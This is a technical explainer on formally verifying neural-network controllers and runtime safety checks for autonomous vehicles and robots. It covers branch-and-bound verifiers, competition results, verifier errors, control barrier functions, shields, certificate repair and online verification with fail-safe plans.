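Bounds computed separately for each unit are often too loose. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The constraint is that the total stays below 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the bound on the total is 2, and the verifier can't prove the constraint. The constraint does hold, because the two outputs are never both positive and so the total never exceeds 1.

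The verifier then splits the problem. If the first unit is on, x is between 0 and 1, so the second unit is off and the total is at most 1. If the first unit is off, x is between −1 and 0, and the total is again at most 1. Two cases are enough for a proof, although the network has four on-off patterns. In this method, called branch and bound, a verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't yet prove until it has proved them all or found an input that breaks the constraint.

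The number of units that the bounds leave undecided therefore matters more than the total. If the bounds show that 270 of 300 units are always on or always off, at most 2³⁰ patterns remain, or about a billion. The bounds may also rule out most of these patterns, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its units are undecided, without changing its outputs. Developers can also train a network in ways that make it easier to verify.

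Better verifiers compute tighter bounds and process many cases at once on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes a technique that removes inputs a verifier has already proved safe from the cases still open. The technique more than halved running time on networks that help prove a controller stable.

### What verifiers can do now

The best-known test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs such as the distance to the other aircraft, and five possible advisories. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in 2017. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

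The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) still uses these problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three tools ran without a graphics processor.

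The table shows how two of the entrants did on a selection of problems in 2025. α,β-CROWN won the competition and PyRAT came third.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 90.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 20.6% |
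| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100% | 92.7% |
| Simple image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43.0% |

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every database and streaming problem, even though some of those networks are about ten times as large as the CIFAR-100 ones. The choice of tool can matter just as much, as PyRAT's result on the same problems shows.

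The CIFAR-100 figures come from harder-than-average problems, because the benchmark's organisers removed images that a simple method could already verify. But each problem covers only small changes to the pixels of a single photograph. A proof that the network classifies one picture of a cyclist correctly under slight noise does not cover other pictures of cyclists.

The main track of the latest competition, held in July 2026, had 3,373 problems, and the networks ranged from 275 parameters to 138 million. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a new verifier that researchers created in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second.

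The time limits averaged 141 seconds per problem and ranged from about 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for the largest network. Even 20 seconds is 200 times the delivery vehicle's deadline. Designers should therefore do these proofs before deployment, when they can also use them to verify barrier functions, which mark out a region the system can always stay inside.

### Networks that control a moving vehicle

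VNN-COMP tests networks on their own. In a report on a companion competition, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) point out that when a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which then becomes the network's next input. A steering network could keep every command within its limits and still drive the vehicle slowly off the road.

To verify a neural network together with the physical motion it controls, a tool alternates between them. It computes the commands the network could give from the current set of states, then the states those commands could lead to, and repeats this for each step. Each computed set encloses the true one, and any extra space carries over to the next step. If every step made the set 10% wider than necessary, it would be almost 11 times as wide as necessary after the 25 steps needed to come to a stop. The tool can reduce the extra space by splitting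 the set into smaller pieces, but then it has to check each piece.

Some systems have a structure that allows a much faster test. Montazeri and Siami study a machine with a neural network in its control loop, delayed signals and uncertain parameters. The usual approach is to solve a large optimisation problem, which scales poorly with the size of the system and of the network, and must be solved again whenever the assumed delay changes. For systems whose variables never become negative, such as connected tanks described by the amount of liquid in each, Montazeri and Siami enclose the whole network between two linear formulas and then test two matrices. This ran orders of magnitude faster than the usual approach, covered delays of any length, and proved some cases that the usual approach couldn't.

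However, the test proves that the system returns to its resting point, not that it avoids a cyclist. The delivery vehicle also wouldn't qualify for the test without a different model, because it can drift to the left or right of its lane and one of those directions has to be represented by a negative number.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Its model of the network may also differ from the code that runs. Most network verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of almost every operation. For example, in exact arithmetic the function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows, but rounding can make it decrease. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger x.

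Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers that analyse the C code of a program, and so can take rounding into account. They prepared 912 small programs, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and knew the right answer for each. Every tool had 900 seconds and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest. Some of the results were:

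| Tool | Correct | Wrongly "unsafe" | Wrongly "safe" | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 0 (reported as errors) |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 539 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 243 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 482 |

Across all eight tools, 225 of the 1,018 definite verdicts (about 22%) were wrong. Of these, 215 were false alarms. The other ten were missed violations, all among the 34 programs that PeSCo called safe.

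Almost all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread fairly evenly over the 900 seconds. Fast answers from these tools therefore deserve extra suspicion, although speed alone doesn't make a verifier unreliable, since easy problems also have quick proofs. Many of the errors seem to have occurred because, when a program called a standard mathematical function, CBMC usually treated the result as if it could be any number, or any number within a plausible range (−1 to 1 for the cosine), and then reported a failure that could never happen.

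When the researchers supplied code for these functions, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, but PeSCo's rose from 10 to 45. The same change can make some verifiers more accurate and others less, so engineers need to test each configuration they plan to use and repeat the tests after updates. A programming error caused the 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC to give around 300 wrong verdicts each on these programs, and its developers discovered the error only after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

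Specialised network verifiers made far fewer errors in VNN-COMP, where a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 right answers earn, but their results still conflicted. In 2025, NNV classified 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of them, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV includes a method for large networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a constraint on one computer but not on another.

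An "unsafe" verdict is easy to check if the verifier supplies the offending input, because users can run the real code on it and look at the output. A "safe" verdict is harder to confirm. One precaution is to include test problems with hidden counterexamples, as the VNN-COMP benchmark SoundnessBench does, since any "safe" answer to one of these exposes a bug. Another is to require the verifier to output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The VNN-COMP organisers call this a longer-term goal.

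### Estimating the cost before building

Designers can make a rough estimate from four quantities before they write much code:

| Quantity | How the work can grow | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 100 times as many grid cells for each one | Six with one cyclist, ten with two |
| Undecided ReLU units | Up to twice as many cases for each one | 30 units give up to a billion cases |
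| Horizon | In proportion to the number of steps for enclosing sets, exponentially for exhaustive search | 25 steps for a full stop |
| Other road users | Exponentially if checked together, in proportion if checked separately | 12 at a busy junction |

Engineers can run the simple bounding method on a trial network to count the undecided units. To estimate how long the check will take over a longer horizon, they can time a small version and extrapolate. If the check takes one second for eight steps and the time doubles with every further step, 25 steps will take about 36 hours, and it is then better to change the method than to buy a faster computer.

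Engineers then have to measure on a prototype how much solving times vary. Gu and colleagues ran their exhaustive search on ten road scenarios using a laptop. The search took between 54 ms and 29 seconds, with a median of 1.3 seconds and an average of 6.2 seconds. It would have met a 100 ms deadline in only two scenarios. The slowest scenario was the one with two moving vehicles close by, so an average over mostly quiet roads would have hidden the delay.

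The share of checks that finish before the deadline, reported separately for quiet and crowded scenes, is therefore a more useful measure. Runs that time out must count as late, since a tool that fails on the hard problems can look faster if those runs are left out of the average. ESBMC solved only 18% of the programs in the study by Manino and colleagues, so its average solving time would leave out the other 82%.

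The delivery vehicle makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if 99.9% of its checks finish in time, it still has 36 late answers every hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of late answers is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials, drawn from the conditions the vehicle will meet, with no late answers. Consecutive decisions on the same street aren't independent, because a scene that slows down one check will probably slow down the next.

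## Doing the expensive verification before deployment

A proof that takes far longer than the delivery vehicle's 100 ms limit is still useful if engineers finish it before the vehicle leaves the depot and store the result in a form the vehicle can evaluate almost instantly. That form may be an inequality, a table of permitted actions, or a map of the situations in which the controller needs no check.

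### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or positive in states that count as safe and negative in all others. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that every action has to meet. In its simplest form it is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant, measured per second. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it gets closer to zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition therefore stays safe. For h to qualify, the machine must have at least one action within its physical limits that meets the condition in every safe state.

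Suppose the delivery vehicle is d metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling at v m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs v²/12 metres to stop, so a suitable function is h = d − v²/12, the gap that would remain if it braked fully now. At 15 m/s and 25 m from the obstacle, h = 25 − 18.75 = 6.25 m.

The distance shrinks by v metres a second, and the stopping distance changes by va/6 metres a second, where a is the acceleration. With γ = 1 per second, the condition is

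−v − va/6 ≥ −h, which rearranges to a ≤ −6 + 6h/v

At 25 m the limit is −6 + 2.5 = −3.5 m/s², so the vehicle must brake at 3.5 m/s² or harder. At h = 0 the limit is −6 m/s², which is full braking. From a safe state, the condition never requires more than full braking, so the vehicle can always satisfy it.

The choice of γ determines how early the vehicle has to brake. At 15 m/s the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration, γ = 1 | Highest acceleration, γ = 2 |
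|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.25 m | +2.5 m/s² | +11 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 | +6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 6.25 m | −3.5 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.25 m | −5.5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

A higher γ interferes less with the planner, but it leaves less room for error because the vehicle brakes later and harder.

While driving, the vehicle picks the acceleration closest to the planner's proposal that meets the condition. Formally, it minimises (a − proposed a)² subject to the inequality. This is simple with a single inequality, because the vehicle keeps the proposal if it is within the limit and otherwise uses the limit. At 25 m, it replaces a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 3.5 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged.

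When the vehicle can steer and there are several road users, it solves a small quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with one safety inequality for each road user. Ames and colleagues also show how to include a performance goal, such as a cruising speed, that the program can relax when it conflicts with safety. But the safety inequalities for two road users can conflict with each other, as with the two cyclists in the previous section, and the program then has no solution.

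### Finding a barrier function

Finding h takes the most computation. The obvious choice for the vehicle, h = d, fails because the distance changes at a rate of −v regardless of the current acceleration, so the condition would not limit which acceleration to choose.

One remedy that Ames and colleagues describe is to pick an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest safety margin that would occur during it. This method gives d − v²/12. If the manoeuvre has no simple formula, the computer has to simulate it and estimate how h changes with every state variable, which becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

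A computer can also search for a polynomial h that makes certain expressions equal to sums of squares. Sums of squares can never be negative, so the search produces a proof along with h. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, which standard solvers can't handle, so the program fixes some of them, solves for the rest, and then swaps the two groups.

A third method keeps h = d and puts the condition on its second derivative, which does depend on acceleration. For the delivery vehicle, with both of the method's rate constants at 1 per second, this gives a ≤ d − 2v, which is −5 m/s² at 25 m. But if the vehicle follows this limit exactly, it has to brake at about 6.07 m/s² half a second later, slightly more than it can. Designers who use this method need to check the physical limits separately.

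A level drone can't push itself sideways until it tilts, so methods that rely on derivatives of h can break down when it hovers. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan therefore left part of the work until the flight. They proved in advance that a backup controller keeps the drones inside a small safe region. In flight, a computer calculates a set containing every state the drones could reach under the backup controller, allowing for disturbances, and adjusts the planner's command so that they can always get to the safe region.

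For two drones, described by eight variables, the prediction took less than 5 ms and the optimisation less than 1 ms, which allowed 100 updates a second. In a flight test, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, but the filter kept them apart.

### Gaps between the proof and the vehicle

The proof behind a barrier function usually assumes that the machine checks the condition continuously. A computer checks it only at intervals, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that violations can occur between checks. Suppose the delivery vehicle is stopped 1 cm from a wall. Because its speed is zero, the condition permits any acceleration. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check 100 ms later, it would move 1.5 cm in that time, so it hits the wall. Designers can prevent this by adding a margin to h, or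 by also requiring h to stay positive throughout the interval.

The condition also depends on exact knowledge of the state, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that real systems often lack it. If the vehicle's sensors report 25 m and 15 m/s when the true values are 24 m and 15.5 m/s, the true value of h is about 4 m, not 6.25 m. The paper adds a correction that makes the condition robust to such errors, and designers can construct the correction without knowing how large the errors are.

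Ames and colleagues note that if noise pushes a system slightly outside the safe set, a controller that obeys the condition brings it back. This partial safeguard doesn't help the delivery vehicle, because once h is negative, the condition requires braking harder than 6 m/s².

### Shields computed from a model

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "once a valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds". A shield can enforce such rules. It is a runtime check that a program generates in advance from a rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. They generate a shield as follows:

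1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, and a program converts it into a small state machine that keeps track of whatever the rule needs to remember.
2. Engineers write a coarse model of the environment, which must allow everything the real environment can do.
3. The program combines the two into a game. At each turn the environment picks what happens next and the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule.
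4. The program removes every state in which the system has lost, then every state from which the environment can force it into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
5. The finished shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states.

The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off up to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The game has 602 states, and the program produced a shield in less than a second. The program computed that the shield must never open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99.

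A shield can give the learning software a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the software chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield. In a simulated driving task, software without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded version learned faster and never crashed. However, the shield has to stay on after training, because the software may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

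### The size of a shield

Looking up the permitted actions takes very little time, but the shield can be very large. The number of states in the game is the number in the rule's state machine multiplied by the number in the model. As with reachability grids, every extra road user multiplies the total. If the delivery vehicle's model has 1,600 states and each cyclist can be in any of 500, three cyclists bring the total to 200 billion.

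The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the safety rule. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded software that played a submarine video game using raw screen images, but their shield tracked only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had rescued. Splitting the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel also saves work, as in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) developed shields for continuous states and actions, which many robots need.

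Large shields are also hard to review. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) observe that people often find a shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the learned system it supervises. A manufacturer may therefore be able to prove that its shield was right to block a manoeuvre but not to explain why in terms a court would follow.

### Shields that allow some risk

The original shields assume the environment will do the worst thing the model allows. On a street where any pedestrian might step out, such a shield could prevent the vehicle from moving. Newer shields use probabilities instead and block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

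However, a threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. If each decision carried an independent 0.01% chance of a collision, the delivery vehicle, which makes 36,000 decisions an hour, would have a 97% chance of a collision within an hour. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) confirms that standard probabilistic shields do not keep the overall probability of harm below a stated limit. It also proves that no shield can both respect such a limit and be maximally permissive (permit everything that any other safe shield would permit).

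Suppose, for example, that the limit is a 1% risk for the whole trip. Round the next bend the vehicle will meet either a parked lorry or a slow tractor, with equal probability, and overtaking either one carries a 2% risk. A shield can permit overtaking only the lorry or only the tractor, for a total risk of 1%. Permitting both would bring the risk to 2%. Each of these two shields forbids a manoeuvre that the other permits, so the designer has to choose between them.

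Designers can still get a strict guarantee if they accept some unnecessary blocking. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that gives this guarantee during and after training, if the probabilities in the safety model are known.

A buyer should also ask what a shield does when every action exceeds its risk threshold. In that case, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits the least unsafe actions. That may be the best available choice, but it should trigger an alert.

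### Certified and uncertified regions

Engineers can also verify the controller itself and check actions at runtime only where the proof fails. They divide the controller's possible inputs into a certified region, where a verifier has proved that the controller's actions obey the rules, and an uncertified region, where the system checks each action before carrying it out.

Verifiers can't handle networks as large as a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, get round this by splitting the robot's controller in two. A large model takes the camera images and the instruction and summarises them as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this list along with a few direct safety measurements, such as distances to nearby objects, and chooses the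 action. The researchers verify only the small network, but they do so for every possible list, so the result holds even if the large model's summary of the scene is completely wrong.

They tested the design in simulation, with these results:

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Verification time | Actions replaced | Success without → with check | Violations without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
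| 2D playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0.09% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 25 min | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 45 min | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

The verification times are for work done once, before deployment, and Corsi and colleagues give no times for the check during operation. The system still has to determine which region its current input is in, so verifying in advance saves time only if finding the region takes less computation than checking the action directly.

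The replacement rate depends on which situations the robot gets into and what it tries to do there, as well as on the size of the certified region. This is why the custom indoor model had one of the lowest replacement rates despite having the smallest certified share. Performance can suffer even when replacements are rare. With the off-the-shelf model, the check replaced about one action in 90, yet the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. An episode can last 500 steps, so that rate could mean five or six replacements in one attempt, and a safe replacement may be a poor way to reach the goal.

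The certificate is also weaker than a conventional proof. The verifier is designed to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, so the check is not strictly sound, although the simulations recorded no violations. If the delivery vehicle's decisions were spread evenly over such a region, up to 180 an hour could fall in the unsafe part. Real driving decisions aren't spread evenly, so the number could be much lower or much higher.

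The researchers also ran 18 episodes on a real indoor robot. The robot had no collisions with the check, while 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way. This is encouraging, but 18 episodes without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

The rules were simple, such as "do not move forward if an object ahead is within 20 cm". They suit a robot that moves about 6 cm per step, but the delivery vehicle moves 1.5 m between decisions and would need rules that account for its speed. Corsi and colleagues exclude constraints that require understanding a scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

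### When the model is wrong or the world changes

In the previous section's example, a van is parked 20 m ahead of a vehicle moving at 15 m/s. The barrier function gives h = 1.25 m, which counts as safe, and requires braking at 5.5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the vehicle hits the van at 5 m/s. If engineers use h = d − v²/10 instead, the value is −2.5 m, which shows that the vehicle should have started braking earlier. However, this function also makes the vehicle brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

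A wrong model can disable a shield. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the system automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out. From then on, the shield permits every action. Engineers should therefore design the system to switch to the fallback when an observation contradicts the model.

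Errors can also enter before the verified part receives its data. On the real robot, Corsi and colleagues' software replaced missing laser scanner readings with the maximum distance, 3 m. A shiny object that returned no signal would have counted as open space, and the robot could have driven into it even though the certificate for the small network was still valid.

The way engineers express a constraint affects whether the certificate still holds when the robot's surroundings change. The indoor robot's rules use measured distances, so they apply to a new obstacle as soon as the scanner detects it. The outdoor robot's rules use its position on a map, so they don't protect against obstacles that appeared after the engineers wrote them.

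### Repairing a certificate

If a new obstacle does invalidate a certificate, engineers can retrain the controller and prove everything again, but this may take hours. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to redo only the part near the obstacle in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. They start with a controller and a barrier certificate, both of which are neural networks. A barrier certificate resembles a control barrier function but proves the safety of one particular controller.

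Their program draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it. Inside the box, it tries three kinds of repair in order:

1. It keeps the controller and changes only the last layer of the certificate. The certificate's output is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so finding new weights takes only a linear program. The program checks a grid of points, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between.
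2. If no weights work, it adjusts the controller as well.
3. If that also fails, it trains a new controller and certificate for the box alone.

Finally, it verifies that the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system can enter or leave the box.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control problems:

| Problem | Retraining from scratch, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
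|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | No result in 7,200 s | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases, while retraining from scratch failed in 17. For the three cases in which retraining succeeded, the paper reports that repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, with a range of 3.5 to 26. Later repairs were usually faster because the program could start from a certificate it had already repaired. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

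The size of the box affects both whether repair succeeds and how long it takes. By default, the box extends two obstacle widths beyond the obstacle on each side. At 60% of that margin, repair of the third obstacle failed on all four problems. At 140%, the mountain car repair needed the third stage, which took 403 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for the first stage at the default size.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that checks and corrects actions on every run. Over 200 runs with one new obstacle, the shield used 270 seconds of computing time on B1 and 1,403 seconds on the pendulum. Assuming the shield takes the same time on each run, repair uses less computing time in total after about 50 runs on B1 and 133 on the pendulum. For the delivery vehicle, repair might therefore be worthwhile for roadworks that will be on its route for months, but not for a van that will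 be gone in ten minutes.

Repair is also too slow to help in the first encounter. Even the fastest repair took 10.9 seconds, during which the delivery vehicle would travel more than 160 m. Until the repair is finished, the vehicle has to rely on a runtime check or its fallback. The method also assumes that the obstacle's exact position is known and that the system's model of its own motion is correct.

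## Checking each decision during operation within a fixed time

A proof completed before deployment can't cover what a cyclist beside the vehicle is about to do, so the vehicle has to check that while driving. Because some of these checks will finish late, engineers try to design the vehicle to stay safe whether or not a check finishes in time.

### Keeping a verified plan in reserve

The usual method is online verification. The vehicle always follows a plan that a check has already proved safe and that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill at the side of the road. While driving the first part of this plan, the vehicle checks a new one. It adopts the new plan only if the check proves that this plan also ends in a safe state. If the check fails or runs late, the vehicle finishes the old plan.

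For the delivery vehicle at 15 m/s, one round works like this:

1. The vehicle is following plan A, "hold this speed for 100 ms, then brake to a stop". Plan A ends 1.5 + 18.75 = 20.25 m ahead.
2. During those 100 ms, the computer checks plan B, "hold this speed for 200 ms, then brake to a stop". Plan B ends 21.75 m ahead.
3. If the computer proves plan B safe in time, the vehicle switches to it and doesn't brake. Plan B then takes the place of plan A in the next round.
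4. Otherwise the vehicle starts braking at 100 ms, as plan A requires. It needs no new check, because the earlier proof covered the braking too.

On most of a trip the vehicle replaces each plan before it reaches the braking part, so its passengers never notice the reserve.

The safety argument is a proof by induction, which shows that a property holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. In Pek and Althoff's version, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the vehicle starts at a standstill, where staying put is a verified plan. In every later round it has either a newly verified plan or the remainder of the previous one, so it always has a verified plan.

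As in other run time assurance designs, the planner needs no proof, and it can fail to deliver a plan. In the doctoral thesis *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) keeps the verified plan in a separate memory so that the vehicle can still carry it out after a time-out or a fault in the checking computer.

The argument doesn't guarantee progress. If the check rejects every new plan, the vehicle stops and stays where it is until a plan passes.

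### What the argument assumes

The check has to predict what other road users might do, but if it allowed for every physically possible movement, it would rarely find a safe plan. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues therefore aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020).

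When a driver breaks a rule, the software can stop assuming that driver will follow it, for example by raising the top speed it assumes for a speeding car. But the reserve plan was proved safe under the old assumption, so the vehicle may briefly have no verified plan. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing for modest violations from the start, such as other cars driving at 110% of the speed limit, though this causes more false alarms.

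Some guarantees are weaker than legal safety. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) defines a robot as at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving. A stationary robot is never at fault by this definition, even if it has just stopped suddenly in front of a lorry. Buyers should therefore check the exact definition of "safe" in any safety guarantee.

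The state at the end of the plan must also stay safe. A standstill in the middle of a junction does not qualify, so Pek's system accepts only plans that stop before the junction or after it. Following another car at a sufficient distance does qualify. If the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the vehicle, Pek and Althoff give the required distance as

v²/2a − u²/2b + vδ

where v and a are the vehicle's speed and braking, u and b are those of the car ahead, and δ is the delay before the vehicle's own brakes act. Suppose both travel at 15 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and δ is 0.3 s. The delivery vehicle then needs 18.75 − 14.06 + 4.5 = 9.2 m. If the car ahead can in fact brake at 10 m/s², the vehicle needs 12 m, and at 9.2 m it could run into the car.

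Finally, the vehicle has to switch to the reserve plan on time and follow it accurately. Suppose plan A ends 1 m short of a parked van. If the vehicle starts braking 100 ms late, it needs 1.5 m more than planned to stop, so it hits the van at about 2.4 m/s. Designers can allow for small errors in following the plan by treating every obstacle as slightly larger than it is.

### Tests in recorded traffic and on the road

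In the main demonstration, Pek and colleagues replayed critical city scenes recorded in real traffic. The vehicle carried out only safe plans, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

Pek's thesis describes three such scenes from Munich. In the first, the vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the check could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car before a cyclist had passed, so the vehicle followed a reserve plan that would stop it at the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the check verified the turn and the vehicle completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic. With the planner that ignored everyone else, the vehicle braked harder, at up to 6 m/s², but still turned safely after stopping for less than two seconds.

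In the second scene, the vehicle changed lanes in dense traffic. It always had a backup plan, which at first was to swerve back into its old lane, but it never had to use one.

In the third scene, a pedestrian stepped into the road while looking at his phone. The vehicle slowed down in time, but only because the researchers had removed the assumption that he would obey the law and stay on the pavement. They suggest that a separate prediction program could decide which pedestrians to remove this assumption for. The guarantee would then depend on that program choosing correctly.

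Recorded road users also can't react to the vehicle, so these tests don't show what a driver behind would do when it brakes suddenly.

Pek and Althoff tested the method on a real BMW in 127 runs, using foam dummies and simulated road users as obstacles. In some runs they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, and the reserve plan stopped it just in front of the obstacle. The check took 13 ms in that scene, 26 ms when a simulated car cut in and braked, and 23 ms when a pedestrian crossed. The BMW's processor ran at a reduced speed of 1.2 GHz.

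They also recorded a human driver on a 17 km commuter route and worked out afterwards when the check would have intervened. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 ms on average and planning a safe ending took 16.1 ms, which together is about a third of the delivery vehicle's 100 ms. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed to verify the driver's current course. The researchers reviewed each one:

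| Reason for the intervention | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a safe ending | 14 | No |
| Car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions were therefore false alarms, mostly caused by gaps in the model, which engineers can fill. They were also mild, because the vehicle leaves the reserve plan as soon as a new plan passes the check. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

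Vaskov and colleagues reduce computation during operation by doing most of the reachability analysis before deployment. They compute where the robot could go under each of a continuous family of plans, all of which end with braking to a stop. During operation, the robot discards the plans that could bring it into contact with a predicted obstacle and chooses among the rest. If it finds no such plan within a fixed time, it brakes to a stop as its previous plan specifies. In thousands of simulations, the robots were never at fault for a collision. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a Segway and a small electric vehicle.

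### Checks that can stop at any time

A busy city junction can have from a few road users to more than 100, according to Gruber and Althoff in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*. They handle this variation with an anytime algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it is interrupted after a short start-up phase and improves that answer if it has more time.

Such a check is sound only if it starts out conservative. If a program simulates possible futures one after another and finds no collision in 500 simulations, it has proved nothing about the futures it hasn't tried, so it could miss a violation by answering "safe" at that point. A program that starts with too large a region for each road user and then shrinks it can err only by rejecting a safe plan. As with the enclosing boxes in reachability analysis, a plan that avoids the large region also avoids the true one.

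For example, suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and the program needs to know where she could be in two seconds. It can use three models of her movement, from the quickest to compute to the slowest:

- If the program assumes only that she can't exceed 8 m/s, she could be anywhere within 16 m of her present position.
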